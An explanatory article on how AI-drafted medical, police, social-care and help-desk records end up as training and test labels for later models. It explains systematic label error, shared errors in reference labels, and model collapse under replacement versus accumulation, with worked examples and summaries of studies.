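# When AI-written institutional records become training and test labels

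## How AI-written records become labels

Many hospitals, police forces, councils and companies now use AI systems to write the first draft of their records. Software drafts doctors' notes from the audio of medical appointments, police reports from body-camera audio, and case notes from social workers' recorded conversations. An *AI-written record* is an entry in an institution's files whose text or code an AI system drafted, whether or not a person edited it afterwards.

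Developers later use the same files to build new AI systems. To make a model that detects blood clots in the lungs, for example, a data team gathers thousands of past cases and gives each one a *label*, the answer "clot" or "no clot". The model learns from the labelled cases in the *training set*, and the developers then score it on a *test set* of cases they held back. A label that counts as the correct answer in scoring is a *reference label*. When the files contain AI-written records, some of these labels come from AI. A later model trained on records that earlier models helped to write is a *successor model*. How biased such models and their tests become is an open question.

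Concern about training on machine-written text predates today's chatbots. In 2011, researchers at Google proposed watermarking machine translations so that the company could keep its own output out of its training data. Most of the direct evidence about institutional records comes from medicine. Police, social-care and help-desk files seem to become labels in the same way, but far fewer people have measured what happens when they do.

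### One hospital visit

*A prebill control plane for record integrity* (Smith and Judeh, 2026) describes an invented but realistic case. A 34-year-old woman who takes oral contraceptives comes to a crowded emergency department with chest pain and shortness of breath after a long flight. A CT scan confirms a pulmonary embolism, a clot in an artery of the lung. The flight and the contraceptive both matter because doctors treat a clot with an identifiable trigger (a "provoked" clot) differently from one without. Suppose the department uses an *ambient scribe*, a tool that turns a recorded consultation into a draft note, and a research team later wants to study provoked clots.

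1. The scribe records the conversation between the woman and her physician, with her consent.
2. A language model converts the recording into a formatted draft inside the hospital's electronic record. In Smith and Judeh's example the draft shrinks to "Pulmonary embolism. Started on anticoagulation." Every word is true, and the flight and the contraceptive are gone.
3. The physician is supposed to review, edit and sign the draft, which is how Merlino, Blue and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, describe the routine. The signature makes the note a *human-attested entry*, one that a named person has vouched for. It looks the same whether the physician rewrote the draft, fixed one word or only signed. Authorship information disappears here for the first time, unless the hospital keeps the draft next to the final version.
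4. The hospital stores the note, and colleagues rely on it. Togunwa and Platt (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*, observe that people accept such output as simply "the note" unless a glaring error catches someone's eye. Later summaries may copy from it.
5. A coder translates the note into standard diagnosis codes for the insurer, sometimes choosing among codes that another AI tool suggests. A code is a few characters long. It carries no trace of the sentence that supported it, or of who wrote that sentence, so authorship drops out a second time.
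6. Months or years later the research team copies notes, codes and dates into a table. Even if the hospital kept a log of drafts and edits, the log may well stay behind in the clinical system, since an extract holds only the columns that somebody asked for. That is the third loss.
7. The team searches each note for a trigger. It finds none in this one and labels the clot "unprovoked". If the case falls in the training set, a model learns from the mistake. If it falls in the test set, the mistake becomes the correct answer.

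*Provenance* is the record of who or what produced an entry, from which inputs, and who changed it. It is lost at steps 3, 5 and 6. Smith and Judeh list the same gap among the risks of current hospital workflows, where an auditor may be unable to reconstruct what the AI produced, what the clinician changed and what the coder relied on. Smith works for a company that sells documentation services to hospitals, which is a reason for some caution about the remedy they propose and, to a lesser extent, their account of the workflow.

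Everyone in this example followed ordinary practice. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from radiology, in which a patient with a small pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) gets one AI-assisted report after another with the phrase "no acute findings", and a model trained on those reports learns to treat the absence of disease as the norm. Both cases are illustrations, and Smith and Judeh call the size of the effect on later models uncertain. Clinicians were copying errors from one note to the next long before language models existed, so it is fairer to compare AI-written records with those older records than with perfect ones.

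### Random and systematic error

A model can learn well despite a surprising number of wrong labels if the errors are *random*, meaning they are spread across cases with no pattern. Errors are *systematic* when the same kind of case tends to be mislabeled in the same way.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients with lung clots had just taken a long flight, and that 50 of the 1,000 labels are wrong. If the errors are scattered at random, about five fall on travellers, leaving about 95 travellers correctly labelled. The link between flights and clots is still detectable, and more data will make it clearer. Now suppose that all 50 errors fall on travellers, because the scribe tends to leave travel out. The labels are still 95% accurate overall, but half the travellers are mislabelled. More notes from the same scribe will only reinforce the model's underestimate of how much flights matter, and a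 test set drawn from the same files will score that underestimate as correct.

The pattern of the errors can matter more than their number. Togunwa and Platt suspect that AI errors are more uniform from one visit to the next than clinicians' errors, and harder to notice on review. They do not measure this, but it is plausible, because physicians differ in the mistakes they tend to make, while a whole hospital group may use the same product. Some errors may also depend on who the patient is. Togunwa and Platt cite research in which speech recognition made twice as many errors for Black speakers.

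### Text, categories and outcomes

How much AI authorship matters depends on what the developers use as the label. The case of the woman with the clot could provide three quite different labels.

The label may be the text itself. A company that wants a model to write emergency notes trains it to reproduce signed notes, including this AI-drafted one. This use exposes the new model most to the earlier system's habits, because the earlier system's phrasing, usual length and tendency to skip certain things all become part of the target. A physician who leaves a bland but accurate sentence unchanged has unintentionally approved it as an example for the new model to reproduce.

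The label may also be a code or category taken from the text, such as "pulmonary embolism" or "unprovoked". Much of the AI's influence disappears at this step, because many different descriptions of a clot lead to the same code. But if the draft added a diagnosis or dropped a trigger, the category itself can change. AI can also affect the label twice, first through the note and again through the suggested code. These effects may favor certain codes. Togunwa and Platt note that scribes can raise revenue by capturing more billable detail and supporting codes for more complex care. If the extra codes don't match the patients, the result is a systematic error with a financial incentive behind it.

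An outcome measured independently of the note is much safer. The oxygen level in the woman's blood and the date of a patient's death are the same whoever drafted the paperwork. AI-written text can still affect such labels indirectly. Doctors order tests partly on the basis of earlier notes, so an omitted symptom can mean that no measurement exists. Researchers often use billing codes to decide which patients belong in a study. The notes may also serve as the model's input, which is then distorted even though the label is sound. Some apparent outcomes are really categories. A *cause* of death is somebody's written judgement, and "clot visible on CT" usually comes from the radiologist's report, which an AI system may have drafted, rather than from a fresh look at the scan.

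### Police reports, case files and tickets

Draft One, made by the police-equipment company Axon, sends body-camera audio to a version of ChatGPT, which writes a report from the spoken words and does not use the video. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital-rights group that opposes the use of AI for police reports, reconstructed this process from manuals and public records. The officer fills in or deletes bracketed gaps, corrects the text, signs a statement that they have reviewed it, and pastes the report into the department's files. At that time, the first draft was lost when the officer closed the window, but California has since passed a law requiring departments to keep it (Covering Companies, *Axon trades Tasers for tech in software and AI push*, 2025). EFF asks what happens when a report contains the words "the subject made a threatening gesture". The officer may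 have seen the gesture, or the software may have inferred it from the audio. A researcher who later sorts reports by whether the suspect made a threat will get the same label either way.

Axon is also building a feedback loop in which its system learns from reports it helped write. According to Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case*, the company plans to compare AI drafts with the finished reports, extract the edits that an agency makes repeatedly, and apply them to future drafts. It will keep only style and format rules that recur in more than 60% of an agency's pairs of drafts and reports, so the facts of individual cases should not carry over into later drafts.

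Adult social care staff at Newcastle City Council in England record audio in a web application called *Magic Notes*, according to its official transparency record. The supplier's software transcribes and summarises the audio to produce case notes. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by the British charity CARE, mentions reports that such tools have introduced false warnings of suicidal thoughts into official records. If a council later trained a risk model on files that mention suicide, each false warning would count as a true case.

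For support tickets, the evidence comes from the products vendors sell, not from an audit. ServiceNow, whose software runs many corporate IT help desks, offers a feature that drafts the resolution notes when a support worker closes a ticket. It also offers a tool that learns from past tickets to categorise and route new ones. A company that uses both can create its ticket records and train on them within one product. How much the drafted notes affect the later categories is unknown, and the effect may be very small where the tool learns mainly from the customer's description of the problem.

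### How common AI-written records are

The best figures are for American hospitals. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals to a national survey that ran from April to October 2025. The results are weighted to represent the country's non-federal acute care hospitals. Of these hospitals, 73% used ambient documentation and 45% used AI to generate or suggest billing codes from the chart. Overall, 77% used some form of generative AI, up from 32% in 2024.

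These are shares of hospitals, but what matters for a training set is the share of notes that began as AI drafts. That share could be a good deal lower, since a hospital can answer yes when only some of its doctors use the tool. At Cleveland Clinic, for example, Merlino and colleagues, a team from the clinic and its scribe vendor, count 6,130 eligible clinicians, of whom 4,826 had used the scribe at least once. By mid-2026 it had been used in more than 3.5 million patient encounters. Clinicians who had used the scribe at least 50 times turned it on in 70% of eligible encounters, but this figure leaves out everyone who tried it a few times and gave up.

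The gap between having a tool and using it is even wider in British general practice. According to CARE, 98% of GPs have access to AI transcription through one widely used platform. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 1,003 GPs from August 2025, 14% were using an ambient scribe and another 39% intended to start soon. The survey recruited through an online network for doctors, so it may over-represent GPs who are comfortable with software.

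CARE cites research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and public policy, that found 85 local authorities using AI transcription in social care. England has about 150 councils with social-care duties, though the 85 may include councils elsewhere in Britain. This is again a count of institutions, not case notes. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, describes the institute's own interviews, which covered 17 authorities.

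Policing has no comparable national figure, only fragments:

- Axon told Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?* that Draft One had handled 100,000 incident reports in its first year, without a total to set them against.
- The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 Draft One reports from December 2024 to March 2025 when EFF asked. It could do so only because its officers must add a line disclosing the software.
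- Mark43, a rival supplier with more than 300 public-safety agencies as customers, told Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* that dozens were using, testing or evaluating its AI features.
- In a survey by the software vendor behind PowerDMS's *AI in Public Safety* (2026), 22.8% of 1,975 public-safety workers had used AI to support operations. That covers AI of any kind, and firefighters and prison staff as well as police.

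The National Policing Institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026) gives a higher figure, with 83% of agencies at a roundtable having deployed some AI tool. The institute had invited 13 agencies, mostly from the West Coast, and no whole number out of 13 comes to 83%. The figure is weak evidence about police forces in general, and it doesn't measure the use of AI to write reports.

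### Three views of the danger

Researchers who take the problem seriously disagree about what causes the harm. He et al. attribute it to repetition, arguing that when each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output, rare findings fade from the data until the models describe only common patients. The resulting loss of rare cases, variety and accuracy is called *model collapse*. The main experiments by He et al. used *replacement*, in which each generation trains only on the newest model-generated data.

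Others, however, expect human records to prevent collapse, because hospitals usually keep their old files. Under this *accumulation*, new data join all the earlier data, including the human originals. He et al. themselves found that mixing real data back in, together with filtering for quality, preserved diversity.

The remaining view is that the test labels are a greater worry than the training set. If an AI system drafted the reference labels, a model that repeats that system's mistakes will get credit for them. A *shared error* is a case that the tested model and the author of the reference label get wrong in the same way. The score doesn't reveal shared errors, and they can do harm in a single generation, without model collapse.

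Choosing between these views requires knowing how much of the bias in its training labels a successor model picks up, and how much doctors, officers and social workers correct AI drafts before signing them. It also depends on whether an institution can record who wrote each entry, or work it out years later, and whether a small sample that people label from the original evidence can make up for flaws in the other labels.

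## The view that repeated training on AI records erases rare cases

Suppose a hospital's file holds 1,000 chest X-ray reports, and one of them describes a broken rib. A model trained on the file reproduces every frequency exactly, so each report it writes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of describing a broken rib. The hospital then replaces the file with 1,000 of the model's reports. The chance that none of them mentions a broken rib is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model has no example to learn from, so the finding never returns.

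Even if the finding survives, its frequency changes at random from round to round. If the new file happened to contain three reports of broken ribs, the finding would be three times as common for the next model. Nothing corrects the frequency, because under replacement no real patient's report enters the file. Once the frequency reaches zero, it stays there. The following chances of loss assume a perfect model and 1,000 reports per round.

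| Frequency at the start | Gone after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 53% | 63% | 69% |
| 3 in 1,000 | 5% | 15% | 25% | 33% |
| 10 in 1,000 | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 2% |

The current debate starts from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues published in *Nature* in July 2024 and which gave model collapse its name. They proved that, even with a perfect model, all the records eventually become the same kind. The chance that a given kind survives equals its share at the start, so a finding that began at 1 in 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of eventually disappearing. They call the loss of rare events *early* collapse. In *late* collapse, the output hardly varies and barely resembles the original data.

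A measurement loses its extremes in a similar way. Suppose the file holds heart rates that follow a bell curve. Each model estimates the curve's mean and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) from *n* values, then generates *n* new values for its successor. The variance estimates are right on average, but individual estimates are a little low or high. Over many rounds these errors shrink the variance because they multiply. For example, a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original. On average, the logarithm of the variance drops by about 1/(*n* − 1) per round. Shumailov and colleagues proved that for any fixed *n* the variance eventually shrinks to zero, so that every simulated patient has nearly the same heart rate. That rate may differ from the true average, because the estimated mean also drifts from round to round.

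Variance can take a very long time to shrink. With 20 heart rates per round, it typically halves in about 13 rounds, but with 1,000 it takes about 700. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) derives such rates for several simple models and concludes that fairly common words could survive a very large number of rounds. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) judge that variance usually shrinks too slowly to matter in practice.

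Random sampling is mainly likely to erase findings that have only a handful of examples. A file of 200,000 reports would start with about 200 cases of broken ribs, and sampling alone would almost never remove them all in four rounds. If the view is right about large hospitals, something else must be speeding up the loss.

### Faster ways to lose variety

Real models don't copy frequencies perfectly. A model may be too simple for its data, as when a single bell curve has to describe two separate groups of patients. The training procedure may also favour some patterns over others. Shumailov and colleagues list both as sources of error, and more data will not necessarily remove either.

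How the software picks words also matters. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software usually adjusts those probabilities before it picks one. A *temperature* below 1 makes likely words even more likely. *Top-p* sampling discards the least likely words, keeping only the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. In their main experiment on X-ray reports, He and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and a *p* of 0.95.

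If reporting a broken rib depended on a single choice between "fracture", with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and "no fracture", the temperature setting would reduce the chance of "fracture" to about 1 in 19,000. Top-p would then reduce it to zero, because "no fracture" passes the 95% mark by itself. In real text, a finding depends on many words and on what came before them, so the loss is less abrupt. But the settings still favor common findings over rare ones in every round, and generating more reports doesn't reverse this.

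*ForTIFAI* (2025) includes a version of the bell-curve experiment with biased sampling. Each round had 10,000 values, enough to preserve most of the variance for thousands of rounds if the sampling were unbiased, but the variance collapsed rapidly.

Variety can also disappear while the overall spread stays roughly the same. Shi and colleagues trained an image generator on 32,768 small photographs and then, round after round, on its own output. Early generations produced new pictures, but after several rounds the generator could only copy its training images. The pictures had bunched into many tight clusters that together still covered roughly the same range.

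Language models also deteriorate faster than the bell-curve arithmetic predicts. Shumailov and colleagues tested a small one, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text and measured the damage by *perplexity*, a score that rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions had the same average uncertainty as a choice among eight equally likely words.

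The model trained on human text scored 34, and successors trained only on generated text did 20 to 28 points worse. When the researchers gave the ninth generation a passage about medieval church towers, it continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

### Four generations of medical records

He and colleagues extended the question to medicine in January 2026, using more than 800,000 synthetic reports, notes and images. Their largest set of human originals was 216,307 chest X-ray reports that radiologists at a Boston hospital wrote between 2011 and 2016. They also used 790 clinical notes of mixed kinds, 1,000 notes on glaucoma patients from a hospital in Beijing, and discharge summaries from the Boston hospital.

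The procedure was the same for each. A first model, generation 0, learned from the human records and then wrote a synthetic set of the same size. Each later model, up to generation 4, learned only from the synthetic set written by the model before it.

Each generation started from the original general-purpose model rather than from the previous generation's trained model. This is a good design because only the records pass from one generation to the next, so the models can't have got worse simply because the researchers kept training the same one. It is also closer to what a company would do, since companies often start from a ready-made model.

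Most of the text experiments used GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The number of different words in its X-ray reports fell from 12,078 to about 200. In a sample from generation 4, the words for three of the rarer findings (mass, nodule and fracture) did not appear, while those for pneumonia and an enlarged heart still did. For the mixed clinical notes, the number of different medical terms fell from 656 to 222, and perplexity on real notes rose from 17 to 787.

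Qwen3-8B, a newer model with 8 billion parameters, failed in a different way. Over four generations, the vocabulary of its glaucoma notes grew from 11,195 words to 37,456 because the model added irrelevant words, while the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent. Measuring variety by vocabulary size would have shown an improvement despite this decline.

One objection is that these models invented their patients. GPT-2 wrote its X-ray reports from the single prompt "Findings:", whereas a real drafting tool works from a real patient's information. Two of the experiments address this objection. In one, GPT-2 wrote discharge instructions from a patient's diagnoses and medications. Useful content, such as how to take a medicine or when to return to hospital, fell from 7.89 to 1.18 items per 1,000 words.

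The other experiment is more important because it shows that real patient images were not enough to keep the model accurate. R2GenGPT, a model that writes reports from X-rays, had the same 9,781 real images in every generation, and only the reports it learned from were synthetic. Its vocabulary still fell from 8,186 words to 94, and by generation 4 fewer than 1% of its reports were unique. Its detection rates for an enlarged heart, fluid in the lung tissue and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) each dropped below 10%.

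He and colleagues also measured *false reassurance*, in which a report says "no acute findings" although the image shows a critical abnormality. The rate rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. They judged what each image showed using labels that software had extracted from the radiologists' original reports, so the AI-written reports did not affect those labels.

Some other results from the X-ray experiment are unusable because the paper reports them inconsistently. Detection of pneumothorax, its leading example, falls in one passage and rises to nearly every image in another. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the initial share of normal reports and the fall in an overall safety score. The figures for false reassurance and vocabulary agree throughout, but inconsistencies on this scale are a reason to trust the direction of the results more than their exact size.

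In the last test, two physicians edited 100 discharge summaries, four for each of 25 patients, until each was fit to use. They did not know which generation of the model had written which summary. They changed 56.8% of the text when the model had learned from human summaries, 65.4% after one round of synthetic training, and 87.6% on average after two or three rounds. At that point, writing a summary from scratch would probably be quicker. Even before any synthetic training, the model's summaries needed heavy rewriting.

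### Damage that ordinary checks miss

A hospital could stop retraining if it noticed its models getting worse, but supporters of this view have good reason to doubt that it would notice. After four generations of training on synthetic X-ray reports, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 211.5 on real reports but below 2 on its own, because it could predict its own stock phrases almost perfectly. If a hospital tested such a model on recent reports written by models of the same family, the score would look excellent.

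Tests on human text can also reveal the problem late. Zhipeng Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, retrained GPT-2 on its own output for ten generations and tested it on Wikipedia text. Over the first two generations, perplexity improved from 30.9 to 23.0. Meanwhile, the model was concentrating its predictions on fewer words. The *entropy* of its predictions, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probabilities, fell from 3.48 to 2.64. By the tenth generation, perplexity had reached 208. In five runs with a collection of simple stories, entropy had typically halved two generations before perplexity rose sharply. Zhang attributes the delay to average scores depending mostly on common words, which the model loses last.

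Counting rare cases can also mislead. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, worked with small pictures of T-shirts and bags, with bags the rarer group at 20%. Each round used 128 pictures. In the main test, 72 were real and 56 came from the previous model, with some random distortion added. After six rounds, software still classed more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share. The distortion had caused some T-shirts to be classed as bags and had made good examples of bags less typical.

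The same could happen to a diagnosis code. False positives might keep the number of pneumothorax codes steady while clear descriptions of pneumothorax disappeared from the underlying notes. This extrapolates from pictures of clothes, but it suggests that a hospital should look at the records as well as count the codes.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a way to forecast the loss without running six rounds for every possible mixture of data. Their method has three steps:

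1. Train many separate models for a single round, on sets with different numbers of rare examples, and measure how common those examples are in each model's output.
2. Use those results to calculate how likely each number of rare examples is to lead to each other number in the next round.
3. Chain the calculation over six rounds and read off the risk that typical rare cases end below half their proper share.

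For the pictures, the forecasts were off by an average of 3.1 percentage points, compared with 10.8 for the simpler assumption that each model copies the proportions in its training data. In the main test, the method predicted a 34.6% risk, and the researchers observed 35.4%. The method also worked on nine of ten types of model that learned from simple two-dimensional data. The tenth kept changing its behaviour from round to round, so a single round did not predict the others well.

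This makes it possible to predict whether a chosen rare group is at risk, but someone still has to name the group and supply clean examples of it. A hospital could do that for pneumothorax, but not for an unusual presentation that nobody had thought to list, and such cases may be the most likely to be lost.

### Mixing human records back in

He and colleagues tried several ways to stop the loss. They again trained GPT-2 on X-ray reports, usually 5,000 per generation, and varied how many came from radiologists. Perplexity on real reports began at about 5.4. After four generations, it was:

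| Training data in each generation | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|
| No human reports | 211.5 |
| No human reports, with synthetic reports increasing to 25,000 | 346.6 |
| 25% human reports | 8.19 |
| 25% human reports, with filtering for quality | 8.09 |
| 50% human reports | 6.81 |
| 75% human reports | 6.21 |

A 25% share of human reports prevented almost 99% of the rise. This supports the opposing view, that human records protect against collapse, and it comes from the study most often cited as evidence of the danger in medicine. Earlier and later experiments had similar results. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text in each round, performance declined only slightly. In Zhipeng Zhang's test, perplexity in the tenth generation was 29.7 with 10% real text and 208 without it.

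The broken rib example helps explain why a minority of human records has such a large effect. With 25% human records, each generation gets 1,250 human reports, and there is still a 29% chance that none of them mentions a finding with a frequency of 1 in 1,000. But the researchers drew a fresh set of human reports for each generation, so a finding that went missing in one could come back in the next.

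Variety recovered much less than perplexity did. With 25% human reports, GPT-2's output after four generations contained 43 different words, compared with 62 when there were no human reports. That difference may be chance, but either vocabulary is far too small for radiology reports. Zhipeng Zhang's model also remained less varied than at the start, with an entropy of 2.21 against 3.48. Readers who care mainly about rare cases therefore have reason to be cautious about the good perplexity scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that 50% to 75% human data may be necessary.

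Filtering helped modestly. The researchers used a separate model to compare reports, kept the synthetic ones that most resembled real ones, and favored the most unusual human-written ones. With the same 25% share of human-written reports, this raised the vocabulary from 43 words to 93 and left perplexity almost unchanged. The method requires knowing which reports people wrote, and an ordinary hospital file may not show that.

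Adding more synthetic reports made perplexity worse. The runs without human data varied so much (the standard deviation was 209, about as large as the average) that the gap between 211.5 and 346.6 could be partly luck, but the result does rule out a large benefit from volume. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes repeated training as a random walk, in which each model takes a step away from the last and larger samples make the steps smaller. If sampling luck were the main cause of the damage, five times as many reports should have helped a lot. They did not, which suggests that something pushes the models in one direction. The generation settings are an obvious possible cause, though He and colleagues did not test them separately.

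### Would it happen in a hospital?

The models in these experiments are small. GPT-2 was seven years old when the medical study appeared, and Qwen3-8B was trained on only 800 of the glaucoma notes. A larger model might preserve more, but *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites proofs that under replacement the variance collapses whatever the model's capacity. The proofs don't establish how quickly this happens, and a collapse that takes hundreds of generations would not matter to a hospital.

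Total replacement is the harder assumption to defend. It requires that, four times in a row, AI writes every new record and every old record drops out of the training set. Hospitals that use ambient scribes usually still have years of earlier notes, and some of their clinicians still write their own. He et al. acknowledge that real contamination may be more gradual than in their experiment.

*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) ran 192 chains of GPT-2 models and found that the damage grew with the share of synthetic text in the training set. Wang also tested whether text from several models, which is roughly what a hospital with several vendors would have, is safer than text from one. Mixing sources improved perplexity by about two points when the training set had no human text, but gave no benefit when half the text was human. All the sources were versions of GPT-2, however, and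 rival commercial products may differ from one another more than those did.

In the experiments, the people who sign the records did not correct the synthetic text before the next model learned from it. The two physicians edited summaries only at the end, and no model was trained on their edits. Had the researchers trained later models on the edited summaries, those models would have learned mostly from the physicians' own words, because the physicians had replaced most of the text. This kind of correction slows the degradation, and its effect grows as the drafts get worse.

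He and colleagues argue that review fails in practice because busy doctors miss errors in fluent text. Their experiment doesn't test this, since their physicians were assigned to fix every summary and evidently did so. The argument is more convincing for small omissions than for the nonsensical text of generation 4. A doctor will delete a paragraph of nonsense, but may well sign "Pulmonary embolism. Started on anticoagulation." without noticing that the long flight is missing. Repeated training with human review would then lose rare details while the prose stayed good, an outcome milder than the one in the experiments but harder to detect.

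The same arithmetic applies outside medicine. An unusual kind of police stop or a rare help-desk fault can drop out of 1,000 generated records as easily as a broken rib can. The non-medical experiments discussed here used encyclopedia articles, simple stories and Shakespeare, so any estimate of how fast, if at all, rare cases would disappear from police or council files is a guess.

Something like replacement would most plausibly happen if a data team decided to train only on recent records. A hospital may have changed its note templates, bought new scanners or adopted new treatments, and the team could reasonably decide that notes from ten years ago would make the model less accurate. In a small specialty clinic where every doctor uses an AI scribe, the recent records might contain almost no human first drafts and only a few examples of each rare condition.

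## The view that keeping human records prevents collapse

People who expect human records to prevent collapse point out that hospitals, police forces and councils rarely throw away old files when new ones arrive, and that the law often requires them to keep records for years. Even if AI drafts every new note from now on, the next model can still learn from the notes that doctors wrote in 2015.

People who hold this view add that developers filter records before training on them. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that better filtering has steadily improved the data behind the largest language models. Human records were always flawed too. Doctors forgot details, coders picked wrong codes and people copied old text, yet models still learned useful things from those records.

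### Why old labels limit the damage

The difference between replacement and accumulation is easiest to see in linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of measurements. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, April 2024) extended an earlier proof about replacement to cover accumulation.

Suppose a hospital wants to predict a severity score, on a scale of 0 to 100, from measurements such as heart rate and temperature. The calculation uses these symbols:

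- *d* is the number of measurements per patient.
- *T* is the number of patients who get a label in each generation.
- *w*\* is the set of true weights, one for each measurement.
- *σ*² is the variance of the random noise in the labels.
- *n* is the generation. The model in generation 1 learns from human labels.
- *ŵₙ* is the set of weights that the model in generation *n* learns.
- *eₙ* is the error that the noise in generation *n*'s labels adds to the weights when a model learns from those labels alone.

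The patients and their measurements are real throughout, and only the labels come from models. This setup resembles an institution's files more closely than one in which a model also generates the patients. To keep the algebra simple, the same *T* patients get new labels each time. Each new label is the latest model's prediction plus fresh noise.

The first model learns *ŵ*₁ = *w*\* + *e*₁. Under replacement, the second model is trained only on labels scattered around the first model's predictions, so it learns *ŵ*₂ = *ŵ*₁ + *e*₂ = *w*\* + *e*₁ + *e*₂. The weights at generation *n* contain the sum of the errors from *e*₁ to *eₙ*. The errors are independent, so their average squares add up. If one generation contributes a test error of *V*, then *n* generations contribute *nV*.

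Test error here means the average squared difference between the model's prediction for a new patient and the prediction from the true weights. If the measurements are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, then *V* = *σ*²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) for *T* ≥ *d* + 2.

Under accumulation, the model in generation *n* learns from all *n* sets of labels. Because every set covers the same patients, its weights are simply the average of the weights that each set would give alone. The first *n* − 1 sets average to *ŵₙ*₋₁, and the newest set alone would give *ŵₙ*₋₁ + *eₙ*. The average of all *n* is therefore *ŵₙ*₋₁ + *eₙ*/*n*. The new error enters at only 1/*n* of its size, and squaring turns that into 1/*n*². The total test error is

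*V* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

which never exceeds *V* × π²/6, or about 1.64*V*.

For 20 measurements, 221 patients and noise with a standard deviation of 10 points, *V* = 100 × 20/200 = 10. The table gives the test error, with its square root (a typical error in points) in brackets.

| Generation | Replacement | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 (3.2 points) | 10 (3.2 points) |
| 2 | 20 (4.5) | 12.5 (3.5) |
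| 4 | 40 (6.3) | 14.2 (3.8) |
| 10 | 100 (10.0) | 15.5 (3.9) |
| 100 | 1,000 (31.6) | 16.3 (4.0) |
| Limit | none | 16.4 (4.1) |

Accumulation produces less error than replacement partly because it gives later models more data and partly because it keeps the old labels. To separate these effects, Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a regime that discards the old labels but generates more new ones each time, so that the training set is as large as under accumulation. The error then grows roughly as *V* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*), which is much slower than under replacement but has no upper limit.

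*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) later found the same kind of limit in a wider family of statistical models. In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) replaced statements about the average over many hypothetical repetitions with stronger ones that hold with probability 1 for a single sequence of models.

Accumulation also helps with the heart rates and broken ribs from the previous section. With 20 heart rates per round, the variance settles, on average, at about 92% of its original value instead of shrinking to zero, according to a formula that *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* takes from *Collapse or Thrive*. With 1,000 heart rates per round, it settles at 99.8%.

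Four rounds of replacement had a 69% chance of erasing the single broken rib in 1,000 reports. Under accumulation, the original report can't disappear. At worst, it is diluted to one case in 5,000, which happens if four rounds of 1,000 generated reports never mention a broken rib. The chance of that is about 12%.

Old records protect much better against random errors than against systematic ones, because the bound relies on errors that point in different directions. This weakness matters a great deal for institutional records. Suppose that each model-made set of labels is also 2 points too low on average because the drafting tool leaves out certain symptoms. Under replacement, the bias reaches 18 points by generation 10. Under accumulation, the generations add 2/2, 2/3, 2/4 points and so on, so the bias reaches 3.9 points by generation 10 and 8.4 by generation 100, and it never stops growing,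 though very slowly.

### Experiments with accumulated data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Each generation of models produced a new set of stories as large as the original. The models got steadily worse at predicting held-out stories when each new set replaced the earlier ones. When the new sets were added to the earlier ones, models of every size stayed as good or improved slightly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the first generation of text even when that text is AI-written.

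The results for images were less reassuring. When the researchers trained a different kind of model on photographs of faces, its error kept rising under accumulation, though far more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but lost details such as glasses and accessories. People worry about losing rare diagnoses in the same way.

Synthetic text can also be useful. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of web text and machine-written text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same error five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone gave no such advantage, and training on model-generated,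 textbook-style text alone made the results worse in many subject areas.

An ambient scribe's draft is more like the rephrased text because it starts from a real conversation, so there is reason to expect it to do less damage than the invented X-ray reports in He and colleagues' study. But the rephrasing experiment covered only one round of training, and neither it nor the work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues used medical notes.

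### Eight meanings of "model collapse"

Whether the face generator collapsed depends on the definition of collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on the subject and found eight meanings. Collapse can mean a catastrophic rise in average error, any rise at all, or a rise without limit. It can also mean that variety shrinks towards nothing, that distinct groups merge or vanish, or that rare cases disappear. The other two meanings are that invented content appears and that the amount a model gains from additional data changes.

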